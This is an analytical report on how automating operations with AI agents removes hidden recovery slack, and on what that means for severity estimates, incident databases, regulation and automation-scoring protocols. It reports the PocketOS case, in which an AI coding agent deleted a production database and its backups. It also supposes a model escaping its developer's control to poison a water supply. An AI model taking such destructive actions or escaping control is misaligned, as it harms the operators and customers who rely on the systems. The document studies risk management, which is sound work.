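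A better study would stage disturbances. Researchers would randomize the order in which the 20 plants adopt agents, so that plants still waiting could serve as a comparison. Each month, on spare equipment or a realistic simulator, they would give each plant's staff a fault to handle and declare one of the planned protections unavailable. They would record how much of the service the staff restored within four hours and what they used to restore it. A year of tests would give 240 results. If the share of successful recoveries fell from 80 to 65 per cent after the agents arrived, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The evidence would be weaker than 240 independent results would provide, however, because results from the same plant tend to be similar.

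For every resource that helped, the researchers would check whether any plan, budget or contract listed it. This would separate hidden slack from designed redundancy and show whether agents had replaced one with the other. The study would have to run for several years, because manual skills and retired staff's knowledge of the old system fade slowly. The researchers would also need to test different crews each time, since repeated tests would give the same crew extra practice at handling emergencies.

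Half of the staged faults should leave the agents working, and half should disable them. Agents might cut the average recovery time from four hours to one when they are working, but lengthen it to twelve when they are disabled. An average over all the tests would then depend mainly on how often the researchers disabled the agents.

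## What lost slack does to estimates of AI incident severity

Until someone runs a study like that, insurers, regulators and operators have to rely largely on past incidents to estimate how bad an AI incident could become. Severity is how much harm an incident causes if it happens. The recorded harm depends on both the fault and the slack available that day. If the slack later disappears, the same fault will do more harm, and estimates based on the old figures will be too low.

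### One fault and two average losses

Suppose an outage costs a company $1 million a day. An informal recovery, such as restoring a copy that nobody had got round to deleting, usually ends it within a day. When that fails, engineers need 20 days to rebuild the system. If the informal recovery works with probability *s*, the average loss in millions of dollars is *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 20, or 20 − 19*s*.

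At a success rate of 97 per cent, the average outage costs $1.57 million. Suppose the company then hands operations to AI agents, the agents delete the old copies, and the staff who knew how to use them leave. If the success rate falls to 70 per cent, the average outage costs $6.7 million, more than four times as much, even though the fault is the same and outages are no more frequent.

The company would get little warning from its records. At a 97 per cent success rate, there is a 54 per cent chance that 20 outages in a row include no long one. An analyst who saw only short outages would put the average loss at $1 million and might not realise that a 20-day outage was possible. A more careful analyst would allow for the small sample, but 20 successes out of 20 rule out only success rates below about 86 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence), so the average loss could be as high as $3.6 million.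 Even that calculation assumes that future recoveries will go like past ones. After the fall to 70 per cent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that the next three outages were all short.

### Where slack belongs in a risk formula

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the expected loss from an automated decision as the product of the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. They argue that companies spend too much on making models accurate and too little on stopping failures from taking effect.

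Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release reactivated old code. They estimate that a quick way to halt trading, together with human approval of unusual orders, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. This figure is mostly assumption. It depends on a 98 per cent chance of failure, which they calculated by treating the actual loss as the average loss, even though an average can't be inferred from one disaster.

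The formula is still useful, but it has no obvious place for leftover copies or outside help. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm is certain once a faulty output takes effect. This assumption fits second checks and waiting periods, which work before the output takes effect. But at PocketOS, the agent's deletion took effect at once, and Railway undid most of the damage two days later. Slack of this kind reduces severity, which the formula treats as independent of automation.

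If automation also erodes recovery, assuming that severity is fixed hides much of the increase in risk. Suppose a company automates further and doubles the chance that a failure leads to an outage. With severity fixed, its expected loss doubles. If the success rate of informal recovery also falls from 97 to 70 per cent, its expected loss rises about eight and a half times.

### How databases and laws define an incident

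*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions that AI incident databases and laws use, and finds that they differ on whether an event counts as an incident if it could have caused harm but did not.

| Database or law | What counts | Where a rescue could appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Free-text description |
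| OECD reporting framework | Actual harm (an "incident") or an event that could plausibly lead to it (a "hazard") | Optional question about actions taken |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The provider's investigation, which must include corrective action |
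| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model or its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Short free-text statement |

The OECD's framework comes closest to recording how someone averted harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 questions, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory question covers severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster". An optional one covers whether anyone acted to prevent, mitigate, stop or remedy the harm. It is meant for organisations that developed or deployed the AI system, which does not include Railway, even though Railway rescued PocketOS's data.

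The MIT AI Incident Tracker scores severity in more detail. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), it rates each incident from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, with separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm. None of these 30 scores covers harm that somebody prevented.

The EU's definition of a serious incident can exclude an event because slack made the damage reversible. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of losing essential records that nobody can reliably restore. Suppose an AI system destroys a city's register of births and deaths. The provider must report a serious incident if the records are gone for good, but if a clerk finds a recent copy on an old laptop, the disruption no longer meets this part of the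 definition.

For health, however, the draft guidance counts medical treatment needed to prevent a life-threatening injury as serious harm. The statistics therefore include events in which a doctor prevented a worse outcome, but can leave out events in which an engineer did.

Regulators may still hear about some of these rescues. Under the AI Act, a provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, and must send an initial report if it does not yet know whether the damage is irreversible. A rescue that took as long as PocketOS's might therefore be reported. An older EU law on network security, NIS2, also covers incidents that were merely capable of causing severe disruption. But the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems are not yet in force. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027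 as the new starting date for those listed in Annex III.

California's law sets a much higher threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as a cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight. Developers of the most advanced models must report the date of a critical safety incident, why it qualifies, what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

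The Californian law covers four kinds of incident, and only deception is reportable when no harm results. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and tries to poison a city's water, but an operator closes a valve by hand and nobody is hurt. Unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes, the developer would not have to report the event, even though few AI incidents would be more informative.

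### How the databases recorded PocketOS

PocketOS is a good test of these databases because the loss looked very different before and after Railway's rescue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions the rescue in its free-text description, which says the deletion disrupted the company and its customers "before Railway helped recover data". The entry's standard labels cover the type of risk, the stage at which it arose, whether a person or an AI caused it, and whether it was intentional, but not recovery. A researcher counting incidents by label therefore couldn't distinguish this deletion from an irreversible one.

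OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* does not mention that Railway restored the data. Its AI-generated summary says that the agent deleted all the backups and caused "significant data loss". The restoration may be missing because OECD's monitor draws on news reports, many of which came out before it happened.

To be useful for estimating severity, an incident record should include both the initial loss and the final one, and the reason they differ. Someone who relied on the OECD's entry would overestimate what PocketOS lost. But if they knew only that the data was recovered after a weekend, they would underestimate what the same command could do to a customer whose host has no secret backups.

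### Events that never enter the record

PocketOS's data loss became news. At the water plant, the operator learned about the closed bypass by phoning a colleague, so the hospital kept its water and there was no harm to report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists four conditions that a harm must meet to reach a database: somebody can detect it, somebody recognises it as an AI failure, a record of it survives, and the record reaches someone who reports it. If half of all harms met each condition, independently of the others, one in sixteen would reach the database. Events that slack absorbs completely fail the first condition because there is no harm to detect.

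*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of agent failures, catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of them an AI system failed with no attacker involved, and 87 of those 92 failures caused real harm. That share is probably so high because people seldom publicise mistakes that somebody caught, and the true share of agents' mistakes that cause harm is almost certainly lower than 95 per cent. Kumar and colleagues warn that "controls that hold are seldom reported", and the sources for 390 of the 487 events did not describe how any safeguard had performed. They also found too little information on reversibility or financial loss to analyse either.

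If slack absorbs 95 per cent of such mistakes, the 87 harmful failures came from 1,740 mistakes. If it absorbed only 90 per cent, the same 1,740 mistakes would cause 174 harmful failures. The number of harmful failures in the registry would double, and readers would probably conclude that agents had become less reliable.

The registry does not show how much a second check reduces harm. Among events in which a generative AI system acted, 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous systems caused real harm, compared with 8 per cent of those involving systems that needed human approval. But nearly all the events in the approval group were demonstrations by researchers or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, which rarely harm anyone. Only two were attacks or failures in real use. Kumar and colleagues therefore reject any conclusion about the effect of autonomy.

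Losing staff can also make incident records less complete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A company that cut those people might record fewer incidents even as more occurred.

Some industries collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and identifies seven basic choices in designing such a system, including how far a risk must have materialised before anyone reports it. Near-miss reports would show which rescues an industry depends on to prevent harm, but they would not give a failure rate. NASA says that its voluntary reporting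 system for aviation can't show how often events happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

### Forecasts that leave out improvisation

A forecast that counts only documented protections makes the opposite mistake and overestimates the damage. After the PocketOS deletion, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reported that the company was rebuilding its bookings by hand and that recovery would probably take weeks. That estimate was reasonable given what people outside Railway knew, but it was much too long, because Railway had recovered the data by the Sunday.

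The same can happen on a much larger scale. A forecast of the CrowdStrike recovery that counted only CrowdStrike's employees would have predicted a recovery time several times too long, because it would have left out customers' technicians. The Y2K bug also did less damage than many people had forecast, but that is weaker evidence for improvisation, because the forecasts had helped prompt repairs beforehand.

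*Business Interruption Impacts of a Terrorist Attack on the Electric Power System of Los Angeles* (Rose, Oladosu and Liao, 2007) models a total blackout of the city. It estimates that electricity customers could reduce the disruption to their businesses by as much as 86 per cent, for example by making up lost production later. This is a modelled upper figure, not a measurement, but it suggests that a forecast of disruption that ignores such adaptation could be several times too high.

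As slack disappears, forecasts that ignore informal recovery become more accurate, while estimates based on past short outages become less accurate. In the worked example, a forecaster who ignored informal recovery would predict a loss of $20 million per outage. That is nearly 13 times the true average when recovery works 97 per cent of the time, but only three times the true average when it works 70 per cent of the time. An analyst who relied on a record of 20 short outages would predict $1 million, which is about two-thirds of the true average at 97 per cent but less than a sixth of it at 70 per cent.

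### Maersk without the surviving server

The risk analyst Gordon Woo developed a method for learning more from a short historical record, which is to search systematically through past events for ways each could have been worse. Woo (2025), in *Downward Counterfactuals*, defines a downward counterfactual as "a thought about the past where things turned for the worse". Psychologists first used the term, and Woo applied it to natural hazards. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* explains that a list of past earthquakes or floods may cover too short a period to include the worst ones, and that analysts who invent extra scenarios to fill the gap often still miss important ones.

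Other researchers have extended the method to combinations of hazards and human behaviour. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* notes that no databases of such combinations exist, and that a small change for the worse can push a system past a tipping point, after which one loss leads to another. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) proposed applying a version of the method to AI incidents. The method is well suited to studying hidden slack, because an analyst can take a past recovery and ask what would have happened if one unplanned resource had been missing.

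At Maersk, that resource was the domain controller that a power cut had disconnected. It may have shortened the disruption by as much as four weeks, and Maersk still put its loss at up to $300 million. If that loss built up evenly over four weeks, another four weeks of disruption would have doubled it to $600 million. If it built up evenly over two weeks, another four would have tripled it to $900 million.

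An analyst also has to estimate how likely the worse outcome was. The earlier example of 150 controllers, each offline at random times, gives a rough way to do this.

| Time each controller is offline per year | Chance that at least one survives | Average loss if losing them all costs $600 million | Average loss if losing them all costs $900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 hours | 53% | $441 million | $582 million |
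| 9 hours | 14% | $558 million | $816 million |
| Just under 1 hour | 1.5% | $596 million | $891 million |

All these averages are well above the $300 million loss that Maersk recorded. They also rise as the controllers spend less time offline. An insurer that based a similar company's premium on Maersk's actual loss would be assuming that the company would also find a surviving server.

The figures are illustrative. Losses might have slowed as staff got used to working on paper, or sped up as customers left for good. Maersk's engineers might also have found another way to rebuild the accounts, in which case four weeks is too long. Any past event could have been worse in countless ways, so the method is easy to abuse. Analysts can guard against this by changing one thing at a time and giving each change a probability.

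The Cybersecurity News article unintentionally provides a downward counterfactual. It describes in some detail what PocketOS would have gone through if Railway had kept no disaster backups, including weeks of matching payment records to calendars and emails. Most incidents have no such clear account of the harm averted.

### Why near misses reassure people

People tend to judge a lucky escape much as they judge a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. People judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the success, and much less favourably after the failure.

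In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described another experiment, which tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover when a severe sandstorm was likely. They knew that such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

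The people who drove were not entirely unreasonable. A rover with a 40 per cent chance of failing in each storm would survive three only about 22 per cent of the time, so three escapes would be some reason to doubt the official figure. Similarly, a company that has recovered from 20 outages has learned something about its ability to recover. The mistake is to keep relying on that evidence after changing the system that produced it. If the rover's engineers had since fitted thinner wheels, surviving the earlier storms would be much weaker evidence that it would survive the next one.

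How a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, 2012) reports experiments on hurricanes and other hazards in which people became less willing to protect themselves after hearing only that a disaster had not happened. Hearing that it had almost happened counteracted this effect. "Maersk restored its network from a surviving server" and "Maersk came within one power cut of losing every copy" describe the same event, but the second is more likely to make a manager pay for an offline backup.

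### Giving severity as a range

An analyst who estimates severity should therefore state how much slack they assume. For the company in the worked example, the analyst could present the following.

| Success rate of informal recovery | Average loss per outage | Chance of at least one 20-day outage in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | $1.57 million | 26% |
| 86% | $3.66 million | 78% |
| 70% | $6.7 million | 97% |
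| 0% | $20 million | 100% |

The analyst should also name the resources behind each row and say when anyone last used them. A row that depends on an engineer who has since retired is out of date. The analyst should count outages from before and after the agents took over separately, even if this leaves only two or three in the newer count.

The range from $1.57 million to $20 million is useful despite its width because it shows a manager what to find out. Suppose the company has ten outages a year and its recovery rate has fallen to 70 per cent, so it loses an average of $67 million a year. Halving the number of outages would save $33.5 million a year, while restoring the recovery rate to 97 per cent would save $51.3 million. A manager with only a single average of past losses couldn't tell which change would save more.

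The same approach would improve public databases. An entry for PocketOS could record the loss as about two days of disrupted business with Railway's disaster backups and several weeks without them. Researchers could then revise the severity of old incidents if the slack that limited the damage disappeared.

### When many organisations lose the same protection

Now suppose the same fault hits 100 such companies on the same day, and each will lose $1 million if its informal recovery works or $20 million if it doesn't. The total loss depends heavily on whether the recoveries fail independently or together. They might fail together if all 100 companies relied on the same supplier for help, or if the same AI agent had deleted the leftover copies at all of them.

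| How recoveries fail | Success rate at each company | Average total loss | Chance that the total exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 97% | $157 million | Practically zero |
| Independently | 70% | $670 million | About 1 in 8,500 |
| All together | 97% | $157 million | 3% |
| All together | 70% | $670 million | 30% |

The total exceeds $1 billion only if at least 48 of the companies have a long outage. This almost never happens if the recoveries are independent, even after the success rate has fallen to 70 per cent. If the recoveries all fail together, the total is $2 billion. No company could tell from its own records which situation it was in, because its success rate and average loss would be the same in both. An estimate of catastrophic risk that adds up separate companies' losses will therefore get the average total right but can miss the risk of many recoveries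 failing at once.

The $20 million figure may be too low for a widespread failure. A rebuild that normally takes 20 days could take much longer if every company is asking for help at once. Customers would also have fewer alternatives. If one car-rental firm's bookings fail, drivers can go to a competitor, so the public loses less than the firm does, but drivers don't have that option if every firm's bookings fail.

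Some slack, however, grows with the size of the emergency, as the supply of customers' own technicians did after the CrowdStrike update. A government can also suspend rules or call in the army in a national crisis, which it would not do for one firm. Anyone writing a scenario should therefore state which kinds of improvisation are lost and what common cause removes them, rather than assume that every kind disappears at once.

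The way people count incidents can also hide a simultaneous failure. Kumar and colleagues give a malware campaign one entry however many victims it has, so counting entries would not distinguish 100 ruined companies from one. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments as an unsolved problem. The answer can have legal consequences because California's $1 billion threshold applies to property damage from a single incident. If the companies' losses qualified as property damage, 100 losses of $20 million would total $2 billion and exceed the threshold as one incident, but no single loss would come close to it if each were a separate incident.

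Recovery matters even more in the most extreme scenarios. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a severe disaster becomes a permanent collapse of civilisation if people don't keep enough capacity to recover. It notes that dependence on shared models and infrastructure could make failures occur together, and that the same institutions may be responsible for both preventing a disaster and recovering from it. A single cause could then disable both prevention and recovery.

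Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely this is, and they warn against treating evidence of serious disruption as evidence of extinction. People live in many places and circumstances, so some could probably adapt even after a global disaster. Losing hidden slack makes long, widespread outages of power, water or communications more plausible. Anyone who argues that such outages would become permanent must also explain why nobody anywhere could restart the systems by hand or rebuild them.

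## How to find and keep slack before automating

A company that has not yet handed its operations to agents can still find out which resources it needs to recover from failures. It can ask the people who do the work, temporarily remove resources and watch what happens, or score each job before automating it.

### Matching slack to what can go wrong

Tarcisio Saurin and Natalia Werle found little guidance on how to analyse slack, so they set out eleven steps for doing so in *A framework for the analysis of slack in socio-technical systems* (2017). They use "variability" to mean anything that makes one day's work differ from another's, such as a late delivery or an absent colleague.

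1. Set the boundaries of the system and describe its people, technology, organisation and surroundings.
2. List the sources of variability, based on how front-line staff really work.
3. Score the risk of each source, asking staff at several levels.
4. List the units of slack, each a group of similar resources with one purpose.
5. Score how effective staff think each unit is.
6. Work out which sources of variability each unit covers.
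7. Classify each unit, for example by whether somebody designed it, how quickly staff can reach it and how long it lasts.
8. Compare the slack with laws, technical standards and good practice.
9. Compare the risk of each source with its protection, and study past incidents to see which slack worked.
10. Recommend changes.
11. Check the recommendations against general principles for managing complex systems.

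The ninth step gives each source of variability a protection score. A score near zero or below means that slack barely covers that source. At the water plant, one source would be a valve that is not in the position the records show, and the slack covering it would include the colleague from the weekend shift. A manager who wanted to cut that shift could then see which sources would lose protection.

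Saurin and Werle illustrated the method in a hospital maternity ward. They consider it a strength that the method identifies slack that staff have organised for themselves, much of which is hidden. Diaz Cejas (2018) later applied it to a university chemistry laboratory in *Aperfeiçoamentos em uma framework para análise de folgas em Sistemas Sócio-técnicos Complexos*, a dissertation that Saurin supervised. To score risks, Diaz Cejas had experts compare them two at a time instead of sending every member a questionnaire. This was quicker, but asking fewer people makes it easier to miss the only person who remembers a piece of slack, such as a bypass.

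One of the laboratory's jobs was to burn food samples and weigh the ash. Four sources of slack protected it: the students' expertise (0.35), written procedures (0.25), improvisation (0.17) and protective equipment (0.05). Together they came to 0.82 against a total risk of 0.80, a margin of only 0.02.

A master's student then did the test for the first time, following a journal article that left out the step of charring the samples over a gas burner. Late one afternoon, the student put them straight into a furnace at 550°C, meaning to leave them overnight, and they caught fire. Somebody had already switched the furnace off by the time a technician told the student about the black smoke. Diaz Cejas left expertise and procedures out of the score for this incident because neither had helped, and the total slack fell to 0.22 against the same risk of 0.80.

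The lower score was available only afterwards, because a day earlier the analysis would have credited the job with expertise that this student did not have. The job was also a new type of analysis, which the laboratory had rated among its smallest risks, at 0.06 of the 0.80. The four units do not include an alert technician, unless that counts as improvisation. Diaz Cejas accepts that fixed average scores can mislead, especially about what people do. The list of resources is probably more useful than the arithmetic, because it gives a manager something to test.

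### Slack that does harm

Saurin and Werle's method adds new slack only as a last resort, after the analyst has tried to reduce the risk and then to move existing slack to where it is missing. This is because slack has drawbacks besides its cost. Marczyk, Saurin and colleagues (2023), in *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units*, warn that extra people, equipment and procedures create more ways for the parts of a system to interact. Extra barriers can also make staff complacent, and slack can hide waste. One hospital ward had two automatic medicine cabinets because requests for medicines bunched together at certain times of day. Once staff spread the requests out, the ward needed only one cabinet.

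Protecting against one risk can increase another. Diaz Cejas recommended that students in the chemistry laboratory get formal approval to work outside normal hours, so that nobody would be alone with a hazard. The rule might also lead more of them to work during normal hours, when crowding was already a leading risk.

In *The role of Slack in Standardized Work in construction*, Fireman, Saurin and Formoso (2018) noticed a similar conflict on building sites, where too many inspections can take away the freedom experienced workers need to improvise. They matched five ways of providing slack against eight things a building task needs before it can start, such as workers, materials and space. Stocks of materials and part-finished work, the best-known kind of slack, covered only two of the eight. Managers who think of slack only as time, capacity and stock may therefore remove other kinds without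 noticing.

### Taking a resource away to see who needs it

Interviews reveal only what people know they depend on. To find the rest, a company can remove a resource briefly, under supervision, and see what stops working.

In fault injection, engineers break one part on purpose. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program, for example, shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. A rehearsed outage takes away a whole service, and on a day of manual running, staff work without the automation. Before deleting an old system, cautious administrators run a "scream test" by switching it off for a few weeks and waiting for complaints.

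Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes planned outages of Chubby, a Google service that helps programs coordinate with one another. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built software as if it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too, sometimes in ways that users noticed. Google therefore began to switch Chubby off deliberately in any quarter when real faults had not used up the downtime its reliability target allowed. These outages exposed unreasonable dependencies on Chubby soon after teams added them. Chubby's extra reliability had been hidden slack, because other teams relied on it even though no target promised it.

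A scream test, in which staff switch a resource off and wait for complaints, works well for things people use often. If people use a resource once a week on average, at random times, a 30-day test has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one use. If they use it once a year, the chance is 8 per cent. A test would have drawn no complaints about GitLab's spare snapshot or Maersk's disconnected server, because nobody needed either until the other copies were lost.

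Finding that kind of slack requires a practice emergency. A company could tell its engineers that the main database and all its listed backups are gone, then have them rebuild the service on spare machines and write down everything they use. It could then repeat the exercise without the first unlisted resource they used. To find what only an experienced operator knows, the company could have that person spend a week out of reach while colleagues note every question they would have asked, which at the water plant would have included one about the bypass.

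When a test removes a resource, someone must be able to restore it immediately. Tests of a hospital's water supply should be run on a simulator. The company should run these tests both before and after agents arrive so that it can compare the results.

### The Santander protocol

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a protocol for scoring each job before deciding whether to automate it. The protocol comes from the Santander AI Lab, the bank's research group, but is not official Santander policy. A job must pass five gates in order, and the first one it fails determines the outcome.

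| Gate | What it measures | To pass | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Net benefit of automating | At least 15% | Keep the human role |
| 2 | Loss of tacit knowledge | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 3 | Loss of resilience | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 4 | Exposure to regulation | Below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
| 5 | Loss of trust | Below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
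| Final check | Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises |

The tacit-knowledge score is 0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM, where each variable runs from 0 to 1. κ is how much of the job staff could write down, IR is how hard the knowledge would be to rebuild, and CM is how much an error would matter. A job that needs five years' experience and a lot of judgement, and where errors are serious, scores about 0.56 and passes.

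The resilience score is 0.35 × RC + 0.35 × AD + 0.30 × CR. RC (recovery) is higher if the job has no manual backup and the company can't go long without it. AD (adversarial conditions) depends on whether the job now detects new kinds of threat and how many cases it passes to a person. CR (correlation) is the number of automated systems that depend on the job, divided by five and capped at 1.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply this to loan approval. In their example, the job has no manual fallback, and the bank could manage without the job for 24 hours. The job detects no new threats and passes on 20 per cent of cases, and three automated systems depend on it. The three parts come to 0.64, 0.58 and 0.60, so the score is about 0.61. The job clears the resilience gate even though nobody could do it by hand if the system failed. In Britain it would then fail the regulatory gate, at 0.85, and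 a person would have to supervise it.

The protocol produces different answers from a cost comparison. In four other examples, automation would halve the cost of the job, so a manager looking only at savings would automate all four. The protocol calls for automating invoice entry, giving managers' coaches an AI assistant, and keeping people in charge of reviewing major technical designs and of the first response to computer failures. First response, which Boris Tane wants to give to agents, scores 0.82 for resilience risk.

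### Where the protocol is weak

The laboratory set the weights by internal consensus, not from data on what happened after companies automated. No choice of weights could raise the loan job's total to 0.70, because its three parts lie between 0.58 and 0.64. The inputs matter more here than the weights, since the job would score 0.73 and fail if five systems depended on it instead of three.

A company may not know some of those inputs. One question on the form is whether a manual backup exists, and the accounting firm that had forgotten how to do its clients' books would have sincerely answered yes. A manager at the water plant would describe closing a valve as a fully documented job with no exceptions, because the phone call left no record. The form would be more informative if it recorded when staff last did the job by hand and how long it took.

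One part of the resilience score seems to be backwards. Detecting new threats lowers a job's risk score, which makes the job easier to automate, although its staff are the ones a company would miss most. For example, two teams that respond to computer failures might each have no manual fallback, a one-hour limit on downtime, five dependent systems and 10 per cent of cases passed on. If only one of them detects new threats, it scores 0.66 and passes the gate for automation, while the other scores 0.83 and does not.

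The protocol also projects scores up to five years ahead, assuming that resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. After five years, the loan job would drop from 0.61 to 0.51. A job that fails today at 0.78 would drop to 0.68, and the bank would reconsider automating it. AI may well become more reliable, but Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also write that manual fallbacks atrophy as automation builds up. If the risk instead rose by 0.03 a year, the rate they assume for tacit knowledge, the loan job would reach 0.76 in five years and fail. The laboratory has not yet built these projections into its software.

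A separate warning covers whole processes, because automating several jobs that are each safe to automate may leave nobody who can step in. It appears when automated tasks make up at least 80 per cent of a process's time, unless the law requires a person at any step. A process of 100 equally long steps could therefore be 99 per cent automated without a warning if the remaining step was a legally required signature, even though the person signing may not know how to do the other 99. A bank that chose to keep an experienced underwriter for a fifth of the process's time would still get the warning. Because the percentage is weighted by time, it also barely reflects brief checks such as the operator's phone call, which took only a few minutes.

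For now, the protocol is more useful as a list of questions to ask before automating than as a source of answers. Its examples are all invented profiles of typical jobs. The laboratory is comparing the protocol with past decisions but has no results yet, and nobody has measured whether two analysts would fill in the form the same way. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could adjust the settings to approve cuts it had already chosen, so they require a signed and dated record of every change.

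### Fixed reserves and shared ones

Once a company knows which slack it needs, it can keep a fixed reserve in each place or share one reserve among several. *Making room for slack* points out that a system that borrows resources when it needs them costs more to design than a standing buffer but less to run. It also leaves less for cost-cutters to remove.

Suppose ten water plants each have a 10 per cent chance of needing an extra engineer in any given week. If every plant employs its own spare, the group pays for ten. A shared pool of three would be too small in only 1.3 per cent of weeks, provided the plants' problems are unrelated. If a faulty update hits all ten at once, seven plants will not get the extra engineer they need. Sharing therefore suits local faults, and anything that could fail everywhere on the same day needs a fixed reserve. An agent could assign the shared engineers efficiently,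 but the plants would also need a way to assign them when the agent is down.

The Brazilian hospital that Marczyk and colleagues studied relied on space borrowed from other departments during the Covid pandemic. It had 48 beds in the four intensive-care units it used for Covid patients. In April 2020 it added 22 more by moving bone-marrow patients to a surgical ward, which was possible only because the ward was empty after the hospital suspended non-urgent operations. In March and April 2021, when cases there reached their highest peak, it added another 30 in a surgical recovery room. The borrowed space was not as good as the purpose-built units.

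Even a company famous for removing waste can keep fixed reserves. Fireman and colleagues cite a description of Toyota assembly lines that ran two eight-hour shifts with a four-hour gap between them, so a shift that fell behind could catch up. The gap had a stated purpose, which probably made it easier to defend than an empty room.

A reserve that managers are afraid to use provides little protection. *Cut them some slack*, a study of hospital staffing, reports that Dutch hospitals had an average operating margin of 1.7 per cent in 2021, and suggests that such thin margins may make hospitals reluctant to spend their reserves. It recommends that health systems reward hospitals for building reserves.

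### Whether to write slack down

A list of unused resources also shows where money might be saved. Marczyk and colleagues measured some slack as the amount above the legal minimum. Brazilian rules imply a minimum of about 10 square metres for a patient room, so a 19-square-metre room had 90 per cent slack. An administrator short of money could use that figure to justify halving the room. Under the American minimum of 18 square metres, the same room would have only about 6 per cent slack.

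Staff understand this risk, which is one reason nurses in full hospitals hide beds. If managers cut the first resources that people report, people will stop reporting them.

Keeping slack secret used to help protect it, but secrecy helps much less against an agent that can examine each resource for a few cents. An unlisted resource looks unwanted to the agent, so the case for listing slack grows stronger as companies automate.

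An entry that gives only the cost, such as "Shift overlap, $20,000 a year", invites a cut. Slack like this is much safer if the entry also includes the estimated $60,000 a year in accident losses that the overlap prevents. Such estimates are rare. In *The cost-benefit of slack in production planning and control in construction projects*, Marion, Saurin and Viana (2025) observe that construction managers often decide about slack under time pressure and without monetary data, and propose a method for weighing its costs and benefits.

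Each entry should also name an owner and give the date somebody last used or tested the resource. The company could then forbid anyone to remove a listed resource until staff have recovered from a practice emergency without it. An agent told to cut costs should be able to read the list but not change it.

### What the law requires

A legal duty protects slack better than an internal rule because a manager can't waive it to save money. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to Google's research programme of that name) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must record which computer systems their business functions depend on, and most must maintain spare computing capacity. When they restore backups using their own systems, they must use ones that are physically and logically separate from the originals. They also need a plan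 for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, which would include an AI model's supplier if an agent did that work.

The Act also requires most firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after any substantive change to the systems that support critical functions. Handing such a system to an agent would presumably count as a substantive change. A bank would then have to test its recovery plans with the agent in place, while the people who used to run the system might still be available to answer questions.

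These duties mainly protect designed redundancy, so a bank can comply without knowing which clerk remembers the old procedure. The EU's NIS2 law, which covers water and electricity companies, likewise calls for backup management, disaster recovery and crisis management.

British financial regulators focus on whether a firm can recover in time. A firm must decide how long each important service could be down before the harm became intolerable, and since March 2025 it has had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. Any resource that speeds up recovery helps a firm comply, even if nobody planned it. But a firm could pass a test because of hidden slack, conclude that it has capacity to spare, and then cut the people who got it through. A regulator could guard against this by asking firms to list everything staff used during the test and to test again when any of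 it is lost.
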